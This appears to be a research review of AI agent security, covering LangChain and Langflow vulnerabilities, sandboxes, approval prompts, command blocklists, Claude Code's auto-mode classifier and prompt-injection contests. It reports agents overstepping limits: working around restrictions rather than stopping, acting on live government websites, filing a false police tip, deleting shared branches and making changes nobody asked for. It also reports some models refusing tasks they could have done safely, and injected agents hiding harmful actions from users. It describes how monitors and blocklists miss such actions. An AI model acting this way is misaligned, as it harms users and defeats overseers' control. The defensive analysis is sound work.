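A developer can make an agent insecure without writing faulty code. Goel describes a company agent that uses one login with broad access to answer every employee, so an employee who can't open a private project can ask the agent to fetch it. The developer can prevent this by giving the agent a token limited to what the employee making the request is allowed to see, but the framework cannot determine who should have access to what.

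Responsibility for default settings is harder to assign. The framework's makers choose them and developers can change them, but many developers never check them.

### LangChain's flaws

LangChain's first well-known flaws, in 2023, were in components that prompted a model to solve a problem by writing Python code and then ran that code. Anyone who could influence the question could get the component to run code of their choice. LangChain moved some of these components into a separate package for experimental code, and by 2024 it paid no rewards for flaws in that package. The move warned developers about the danger but did not make the components safer to use.

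The most serious recent flaw, CVE-2025-68664, is in how LangChain saves objects as text and rebuilds them later. LangChain identifies its own objects with an internal marker in the text, but two of its functions did not check whether outside data already contained that marker. An attacker could therefore pass off ordinary data as a LangChain object and extract secrets such as access keys when the application reloaded it.

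OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) rates the severity of a LangChain flaw at 9.3 out of 10. The security company Cyata, whose researcher found the flaw, stresses that it was in the core package, so developers could not avoid it by leaving out an optional tool. The attacker's data could come from a model's answer after a prompt injection or directly from a user.

eWEEK's *LangChain AI Vulnerability Exposes Millions of Apps* reports that LangChain received the report on 4 December 2025 and published its advisory on 24 December, with fixed versions available. The "millions" in that title is a loose figure, because an application was vulnerable only if it passed an outsider's data through the affected functions. The repair added an allowlist of objects that LangChain may rebuild and stopped it from loading secrets automatically.

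Older parts of LangChain kept using allowlists that were too broad. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (May 2026) reports that some of these parts still accepted every type of LangChain object. Attackers could therefore create LangChain objects that the application did not need, though not arbitrary Python objects.

Responsibility for a vulnerability can be shared between a framework and the developers who use it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 8.3, in LangChain's prompt templates, which are texts with blanks for the application to fill. An attacker who could write the template itself, and not just fill its blanks, could reach the program's internal data. LangChain gave templates too much access, but the attack also required a developer to accept a template from an untrusted source.

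Action1's *CVE-2025-68664* reports working demonstration code for the flaw in reloading data. It reports no confirmed exploitation of two less severe flaws in LangChain and its companion framework LangGraph. According to CVEFeed's *LANGCHAIN CORE*, as of March 2026 the catalogue of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, contained none from LangChain's core package. This is less reassuring than it would be for a finished product, because a company whose application is attacked may never trace the cause to LangChain.

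### Langflow's flaws

Langflow runs Python code that its users write. The project warns that this code has full access to the server's files and network, and that nothing isolates users who share a Langflow process. Whoever runs the server must provide the isolation. Without it, anyone who gets past the login can take over the server.

Langflow's function for checking users' code ran code from anyone who sent it a request, so attackers could exploit the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, without logging in. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) gives the severity as 9.8. The flaw became public on 7 April 2025, about two years after Langflow appeared, and version 1.3.0 fixed it. CISA listed it as exploited on 5 May.

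The function still ran code without a sandbox for any logged-in user. Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) lists this as a separate flaw, published in July 2026, with a severity of 9.9.

Requiring a login did little to protect servers that used automatic login, which signs in every visitor as an administrator. According to a post on X reproduced by Intruder, another flaw, CVE-2026-9198, combines this setting with the code-checking function. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reports in *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* that the flaw let strangers run code on default installations. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue in August.

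Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that by 1 September attackers were also exploiting CVE-2026-0768, another critical flaw that let strangers run Python code.

In late October, IBM disclosed two more Langflow flaws that attackers could exploit without an account, both with a severity of 9.8. The first was an incomplete repair of automatic login. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that earlier fixes had shortened the automatic session, but Langflow still gave one to anyone who requested it. The second flaw let attackers run code through Langflow's MCP connection.

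The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that Langflow 1.13.0 fixed both flaws and turned automatic login off by default. That version came out on 22 October, six days before IBM's announcement. Langflow also released version 1.12.8 that day without the fixes, so people who chose the smaller update stayed exposed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, found no reports of attacks as of 3 November, although a public tool for testing the login flaw already existed.

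Several other repairs were also incomplete:

- IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* describes an earlier fix for MCP connections that overlooked a default setting. With one optional feature on, Langflow treated strangers as administrators.
- IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* describes a setting that was supposed to block custom code but did not cover one component.

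Langflow has also changed its view of whether ordinary users should be able to run code. An earlier version of Langflow's *Block custom components* called this "expected behavior" rather than a defect. In a later version, Langflow restricts custom code to administrators by default, including on existing servers after an upgrade. Operators who want the riskier arrangement must now turn the restriction off.

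### Which flaws need a model

Most of the serious flaws would exist in a web application without a language model:

| Flaw | Cause | Does it need a model's output? | Severity | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Treats outside data as its own object | No, though it can arrive that way | 9.3 | Demonstrated |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Runs code without a login | No | 9.8 | Exploited |
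| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | Runs strangers' code on default installations | No | 9.8 | Exploited |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0768 | Runs code without a login | No | Critical | Exploited |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-110186 | Runs code through MCP without a login | No | 9.8 | None reported by 3 November 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-110193 | Lets a user run commands through the built-in assistant | Yes, when the assistant writes the code | 8.8 | None reported by 3 November 2026 |

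The assistant in the last row writes Python components for users. Langflow checked the assistant's code partly by running it, so a user who could influence the model's answer could run code on the server before anyone accepted the component. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* describes related weaknesses in how Langflow scanned and restricted such code. These flaws matter most on servers where the operator bars ordinary users from running their own code, since users on other servers can already do so.

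The three exploited flaws in the table all let strangers run code. An attacker can search the internet for vulnerable servers and send each the same request, without having to manipulate a model. Attacks through a model may also be harder to notice, so the record of known exploitation probably understates them.

Attackers also keep using old flaws. Posts that Intruder collected in November 2026 describe an attacker who tried CVE-2025-3248 on a decoy server, looking for keys to AI services, 19 months after the flaw became public.

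### IBM's test of a platform for building agents

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues, the IBM researchers who tested a GitHub assistant, also tested a proprietary platform for building agents. Customers could build a chatbot, give it tools and publish it at a public web address. The researchers looked at what a customer could do to the computers that ran these agents.

Two of the tools ran Python code by design. One was an interpreter for code that the model wrote. When the researchers asked for code that would give them remote access to the server, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The other let customers write their own tools and had a test page that ran their code directly, so the model could not refuse to run it.

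Running customers' code was not a flaw in itself, because that was the purpose of the tools. The problem was the container in which the code ran:

- It could connect to any outside address.
- It placed few limits on the requests a program could make to the operating system.
- It held certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could help an attacker get further into the company's systems.
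- It kept some data between sessions, so one customer might find another's files.

The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw it as a place to experiment. They assumed that customers would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Customers could choose safer tools for their own agents, but they could not repair the provider's containers. Langflow takes a similar position, which is easier to defend when the people who run the server also control its isolation.

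Eykholt and colleagues argue that typical developers and users lack the expertise to secure agents themselves. They want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call.

### Frameworks and coding agents under the same test

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested coding agents and a framework with the same auditing tool. AgentLens maps a program's components, suspected weaknesses and safeguards, then looks for routes by which outside text could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. A language model writes a conversation of up to five turns to test each route, and AgentLens runs it on the actual program.

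In one test, a project document gave an internal cloud address as the location of technical documentation. Aider asked the user to confirm the download but never checked whether the address was internal, so it sent the request.

The researchers counted a flaw only if a test triggered it, and security experts reviewed the results. They found 44 flaws in five open-source systems:

| System | Type | Lines of code | Flaws |
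|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | Coding agent | 38,246 | 8 |
| Cline | Coding agent | 193,577 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 385,891 | 10 |
| Goose | Coding agent | 106,905 | 12 |
| MetaGPT | Framework | 89,012 | 6 |

MetaGPT had the fewest, but AgentLens found 11 in Langflow in a separate comparison. Most of the coding agents had counts between those of the two frameworks, so the counts give no reason to think that either group is safer.

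In both Aider and MetaGPT, an attacker could supply a coding standard (a document about how to write code for a project) that led the model to write database code open to SQL injection. The CVE records class Aider's flaw as SQL injection and MetaGPT's as code injection, so a count by category would not show that the two tools shared a weakness. MetaGPT and Roo-Code also had similar flaws, which let MetaGPT read files outside the project folder and Roo-Code change them.

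These similarities make sense because all three programs let a model act on text from a project. But MetaGPT is a framework for software work, so it is unusually similar to a coding agent. A framework for customer-service agents might have different flaws.

The sample is also too small to rank the groups, and only 12 of the 44 flaws have public CVE entries. No one knows how many flaws AgentLens missed in these systems. To estimate its accuracy, the researchers tested it on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 on its own found at most two. The model may have seen some of those flaws during training, which would inflate the result.

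### Whether proprietary products are safer

Eykholt and colleagues found basic mistakes in both proprietary products they tested, despite stricter company reviews. Both products ran code with too much access, in containers that could connect to any outside server. The open-source OpenClaw did offer a sandbox, but users had to turn it on.

Neither one team's tests of two products nor published vulnerability counts can show which group has more flaws overall. Anyone can examine Langflow's code, and IBM published 29 further CVEs for it on a single day in October 2026. The researchers reported the flaws they found in the proprietary products to those responsible but did not name the products, so outsiders cannot check whether the flaws have been fixed.

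How a product is hosted may matter more than whether its code is public. Langflow operators, like OpenClaw's users, must install each patch themselves, while the provider of a hosted service does this for its customers. But when many customers share a provider's servers, weak isolation between them can expose them all.

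## Approval prompts, allowlists and sandboxes compared

The containers that Eykholt and colleagues tested did little to confine the code inside them. Confinement is one of four common ways to limit an agent, and most products combine several:

| Method | How it works | What it can guarantee | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The harness asks the user before it acts | The action waits for a person's answer | The user may approve without reading, or may not see what the action does |
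| Command list | The harness compares each command with a list of permitted or forbidden ones | The same text always gets the same answer | The text may not show what the command does |
| Second model | Another model judges each action before it runs | Nothing firm, though it can stop many harmful actions | It misjudges some actions |
| Sandbox | The operating system or a container limits which files and networks a process can reach | The process stays within the limits, unless the sandbox has a flaw | It permits harmful actions inside the limits |

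Approval prompts, allowlists and second models control whether an action may run. A sandbox limits what a running action can reach, so it can contain the damage if one of these checks wrongly allows it. Without a sandbox, an agent's ambient authority means one mistaken approval can expose everything the user can access.

### What four products do by default

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven agent systems in their July 2026 versions. The table below combines its findings with two other studies and Anthropic's documentation from November. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes Codex's network limits, and *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) describes an earlier version of OpenClaw.

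| Product | Default | What runs without asking the user | Network access | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A second model reviews actions ("auto mode") | Reading files, editing the project, and whatever the second model allows | The second model reviews requests. An optional sandbox admits only approved sites | One action, or until the user removes a saved rule |
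| Codex | A sandbox, with a review before the agent goes beyond it | Most work inside the project folder | Off | Written rules apply until someone changes them |
| Gemini CLI | A prompt for each tool call | Very little | Depends on the sandbox policy for the chosen mode | One call, or always |
| OpenClaw | A short list of permitted commands | Six commands | The user's own, unless the user turns on a sandbox | 30 minutes for a command outside the list |

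Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic has since extended that default to interactive sessions on every plan. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it starts in Manual mode and refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for it in advance. A downloaded project's settings can't select auto mode or turn off all prompts, which blocks the kind of change that made the Copilot flaw dangerous.

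Codex relies more on confinement. On Linux, its sandbox cuts off the network and makes the file system read-only except for selected folders. When a command would need the user's approval, a second model can review it, and Codex refuses the command if that model gives no usable answer.

The other systems in the study vary widely. OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project by default. Hermes has no sandbox of its own and leaves isolation to the environment the user runs it in, but it blocks a dozen types of catastrophic command even after the user has turned off other checks. Pi runs its built-in tools without asking. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

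Barbaste and colleagues conclude that sandboxing is a design choice, since some of the largest systems don't use it. It also takes thousands of lines of code to build.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes these rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to a kind of question they answer many times a day.

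The approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were safe. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic-commissioned study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

The testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers also became less attentive during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

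Developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers were with code they had no stake in. But the decline within sessions is harder to explain this way, because the testers had no stake in the code at the beginning either. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was preparing to make auto mode the default.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

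Users pay attention to some approval prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. This may be because plans appear less often and describe the whole task, which makes them easier to judge than a single command.

### Why command lists fail

A list of permitted commands spares users many prompts, but it is safe only if a command's text shows what the command will do. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile the program. The agent proposes the same standard command in two projects, where it runs the steps written in a project file. Those steps delete only the old build files in one project, but also delete the source code and its history in the other. Checking the command alone can't distinguish the two cases.

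IBM's GitHub assistant had a list of permitted commands, some of which could start other programs. According to Eykholt and colleagues, its developers built the list from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those the developers considered dangerous. The harness also had a list of forbidden commands but didn't check it after finding a match on the permitted list, so a forbidden command could get through if it was attached to a permitted one.

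OpenClaw's command policy also judged commands by their wording, and Suwansathit and colleagues trace dozens of its flaws to that one mistake.

Lists of forbidden commands are especially weak because whoever writes them has to foresee every harmful variant. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) summarises a study of 1,709 such lists from public GitHub projects. The researchers used a language model to propose ways around the lists and tested each one in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

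A command allowlist at least keeps unlisted commands from running automatically. It can work well for commands that only read files, but developers also need agents to run tests and build software, and the commands for those tasks run whatever code the project contains.

### How auto mode judges an action

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow each action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

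1. The harness allows actions that only read or search files, along with those covered by the user's narrower rules. It sets aside broad rules that would let the agent run any code.
2. It also allows the agent to edit files inside the project, since the user can review those changes later.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
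4. If the quick check objects, the classifier considers the same action again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. But the classifier can't check some facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or guessed.

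A separate filter scans tool results for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| Error | Quick check only | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 actions by Anthropic staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a dangerous action the user had not authorised (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
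| Missed an attempt to send data out (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode far less disruptive but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

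Anthropic later hired the safety company Apollo Research to plant artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade them for unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have worked differently from those who didn't.

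### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for work on software systems in which the goal was clear but the target, extent or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decisions with the correct answers.

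Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions, partly because the classifier doesn't review file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions. When the command-line program for a task was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. Auto mode missed 92.9% of unsafe actions in clean-up tasks, where agents did this most often.

Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

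Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. But people often give agents vague requests, and the test shows that auto mode can offer little protection when they do.

In October, Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on two sets of tasks. Each of SABER's 682 tasks is a reasonable request that causes harm, such as leaking a password, if the agent carries it out carelessly. In the 102 tasks of YoloFS-Ext, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

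The researchers compared existing systems with their own, Caper. It runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts. A second model then judges those effects, and Caper either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

| Approval system | Harm in SABER | Harm from hidden code | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
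| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The agent in all four rows was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, and an OpenAI model replaced auto mode's usual classifier. The results are therefore evidence about auto mode's design and may not match its performance with Anthropic's models.

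The large improvement on hidden code supports the explanation of why command lists fail. A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem. When the researchers gave Caper's reviewer the whole conversation but no record of the command's effects, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it could not tell them from the dangerous tasks.

Caper can't undo anything that happens outside its sandbox, so it has to keep commands off the network during the trial run. An attacker could also write a program that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful until later. Neither set of tasks included such an attack.

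### What a sandbox does and does not stop

Most products use a sandbox as a permanent boundary rather than a place for trial runs. The operating system enforces the boundary whatever the model decides, so a successful prompt injection doesn't remove it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary.

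A sandbox has to limit both files and network access, as Claude Code's does. If it limits only files, the agent can still send the project's code to an outsider. If it limits only the network, the agent can still change or delete files elsewhere on the computer.

A sandbox can't distinguish useful work from damage within its limits. The agent needs write access to change the project, and that access also lets it delete the project. Wu and colleagues point out that most of the harms in their tests would take place inside Codex's default sandbox, so Codex's second model would never review them. Backups outside the sandbox would help, because the agent couldn't delete them.

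Users also weaken the boundary when they open it for legitimate work. An agent may need to download packages or submit code, and each site it can contact is a possible route for stolen data. The attacker in the EchoLeak case used an approved Microsoft service this way. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its own designs partly because of failures along permitted network routes. Anthropic says it has put more engineering work into containment than into supervising individual actions, but that many of its most surprising security failures have also been in containment.

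Bugs can break the boundary too. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, entrants attacked Claude Code, Codex and Cursor through ordinary use. The rules excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode or only made the model produce forbidden output. According to Rashidi, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products, although the vendors already knew about several of those in Claude Code and Codex.

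### Harm without an attacker

Agents also cause harm by misunderstanding a request or doing more than the user wanted. ClawsBench tests this with simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Li, Choe and colleagues ran 7,224 trials with six models in OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

When the agents had instructions for using the services and a set of safety rules, they completed 39 to 64% of the ordinary tasks. On 24 separate safety tasks, they took a harmful action in 7 to 33% of trials. The researchers designed these safety tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use. Some of the tasks also contained planted instructions, so the rates include prompt injection.

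Several of the failures involved no attacker:

- Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent email filters when the user had asked for a single clean-up.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sharing a blog draft that was meant to be public after the user asked it to secure sensitive files.
- In one task, a legal document said not to change any contracts until the client had been notified. Sonnet noticed this but mistook it for a prompt injection, which its safety rules told it to ignore, and changed all five contracts.

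The rate of harmful actions depended partly on the harness. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was 33% in Gemini CLI and 23% in OpenClaw, a difference the researchers attribute to Gemini CLI's "fail-open" safety design. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate in OpenClaw, at 7%, but partly because it refused some tasks it could have done safely. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

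Anthropic's internal incident log includes similar mistakes from real work. In one case, Claude misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. In another, Claude tried to change a production database.

Auto mode stopped a potentially larger loss at Anthropic. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A sandbox on the engineer's computer might not have prevented this, because the agent was using legitimate access to other machines.

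On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude acting on real websites when nobody had intended it to. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

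In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, an incident covered by Fortune and The Business Times. The tip was marked as spam, but it took two months for the incident to be detected and reported, which the police called "unacceptable".

These cases show a weakness in relying on refusals alone. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent is instructed not to work around a block, but it may try another route anyway. A network limit would have stopped the test agents from reaching the police website whatever they tried.

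### The Binance theft

An agent's access also determines what an attacker gains by taking it over. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The AI tool was Binance's own. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI.

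Segal's reading fits Hardy's confused deputy. A company that gives an internal tool access to valuable systems has to protect that tool as carefully as a senior employee's account. IBM's test showed that monitoring may not catch the misuse of a trusted tool.

The evidence supports only a limited conclusion about agents. The account of the attackers' methods comes from the victim's investigation, and "hijacked" could mean a prompt injection, a stolen login or an ordinary bug, each of which would need a different fix. The attackers also targeted people through sham interviews, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to the AI tool.

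### When to interrupt the user

The argument for approval prompts is that users have information that a second model lacks, such as whether a server is in live use or a colleague still needs a file. Anthropic itself recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems and says auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Its *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer who uses auto mode for most work but checks every tool call by hand when the agent can change live systems.

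The argument against approval prompts is that each routine prompt makes the next one easier to ignore. Prompts also prevent agents from working overnight or through long tasks. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies submit about 25% more code changes, although more productive developers may have adopted it sooner. Users who find the prompts intolerable may turn off every check, which is worse than an imperfect reviewer.

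Sandboxes reduce this conflict but take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that users must configure each new capability and that anything needing network access weakens the isolation. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, in which users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions.

It would be better to let the agent work freely in a sandbox on files that the user can restore, and to reserve approval prompts for actions that reach outside the sandbox or can't be undone. Users would then see fewer prompts and have more reason to read them. The prompts would also need to describe an action's effects, because a user who sees only the command can let a harmful action through, just as an allowlist can.

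## How often prompt injection succeeds and what reduces it

Sandboxes and approval prompts limit the damage after a model has followed an attacker's instructions. It is hard to establish how often models follow such instructions, because published success rates range from zero to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers build their tests.

### How researchers measure it

To test indirect injection, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, choose a goal for the attacker, and plant text in something the agent will read. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

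*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant follows them, the user misses the deadline.

AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, also pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, so researchers can run the same attacks against different models and defences. It covers agents that call tools, but not coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen.

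The measured success rate of prompt injection depends on how a study defines success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used AgentDojo to test both automated attacks and attacks written by human contestants. An automated attack counted as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal, but a contestant's attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's task.

### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

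A fixed set of attacks makes defences easy to compare. However, developers can tune a defence until it stops every attack in the set, while a real attacker can write a new message when one fails.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, the attackers adapted their methods to each defence. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), they got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning, random search and human ingenuity. Dziemian and colleagues add that adaptive attacks easily beat defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

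The human contest covered ten models and five defences. For each challenge, the organisers paid $200 for the shortest text that worked. Anyone could take the prize by finding a shorter one, so contestants had a reason to keep improving attacks that had already succeeded.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* applies the same idea to agents that browse the web. Its ordinary attacker doesn't know the defence and always uses the same pop-up and landing page. Its adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds against the defended agent and sees the agent's responses or the defence's explanations. These explanations help the attacker write the next version of the attack, which was also a problem with the GitHub assistant that IBM tested.

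Real attackers can often buy the same product as the victim and practise on a private account before making contact. This gives them feedback they would rarely get during the attack itself, since someone who emails a stranger's assistant rarely sees what it did.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was the largest recent public competition devoted to indirect injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

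Every model failed at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Participants found a working attack against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13 of them. The average rates also differed by type of agent:

- Agents that call tools, for example to shop or manage a home: 4.8%
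- Agents that operate a computer through its screen: 3.1%
- Coding agents: 2.5%.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it in its final answer to the user. The success rates therefore understate how often agents carried out the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in roughly 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those.

The contest also favoured the attackers because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong for expert attackers, because the rates average over everyone who took part and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier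 to attack.

Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, and all three companies had models in the contest. The organisers reduced the scope for bias by hiding the models' names from participants. Most models also faced a similar number of attackers.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. This is another reason to distrust tests that use a fixed set of attacks. If the set is filled with attacks on weak models, a strong model will look safer than it is against an attacker who targets it specifically.

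An earlier contest was larger but mixed direct and indirect attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, for an overall rate of 12.7%.

The success rates of the two contests depend on which attempts are counted, so they don't show that agents became many times safer from one contest to the next. The 2025 contest had just over 62,000 successes, which is 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts, so its 12.7% rate must use a narrower count. The 2026 contest's overall rate rises from 3.2% to 12.8% if the count includes only the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging.

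### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the figures here are for their predecessors. Anthropic has tested coding, computer use and browser use separately, each against attackers who adapt, and has also run a live bug bounty.

| Setting | Model | Attack success rate |
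|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Computer use, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% within 200 attempts |

The coding figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that went through the Fable 5 card. The browser figure comes from The Decoder, and the computer-use figures come from VentureBeat.

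The computer-use figures are the oldest, from February 2026, and probably overstate the danger for current models. Anthropic says that Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection, with improvements in all three settings. The browser result is impressive but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of situations, up to 2.3% of all such situations could still be vulnerable.

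OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one indirect injection figure for each model, with all settings combined. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, against 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family, resisted 97.13%, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), so it failed about 14 times as often as Astra.

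One of OpenAI's alignment tests comes close to measuring how often prompt injection succeeds against a browsing agent. The agent had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is a poor guide to everyday browsing.

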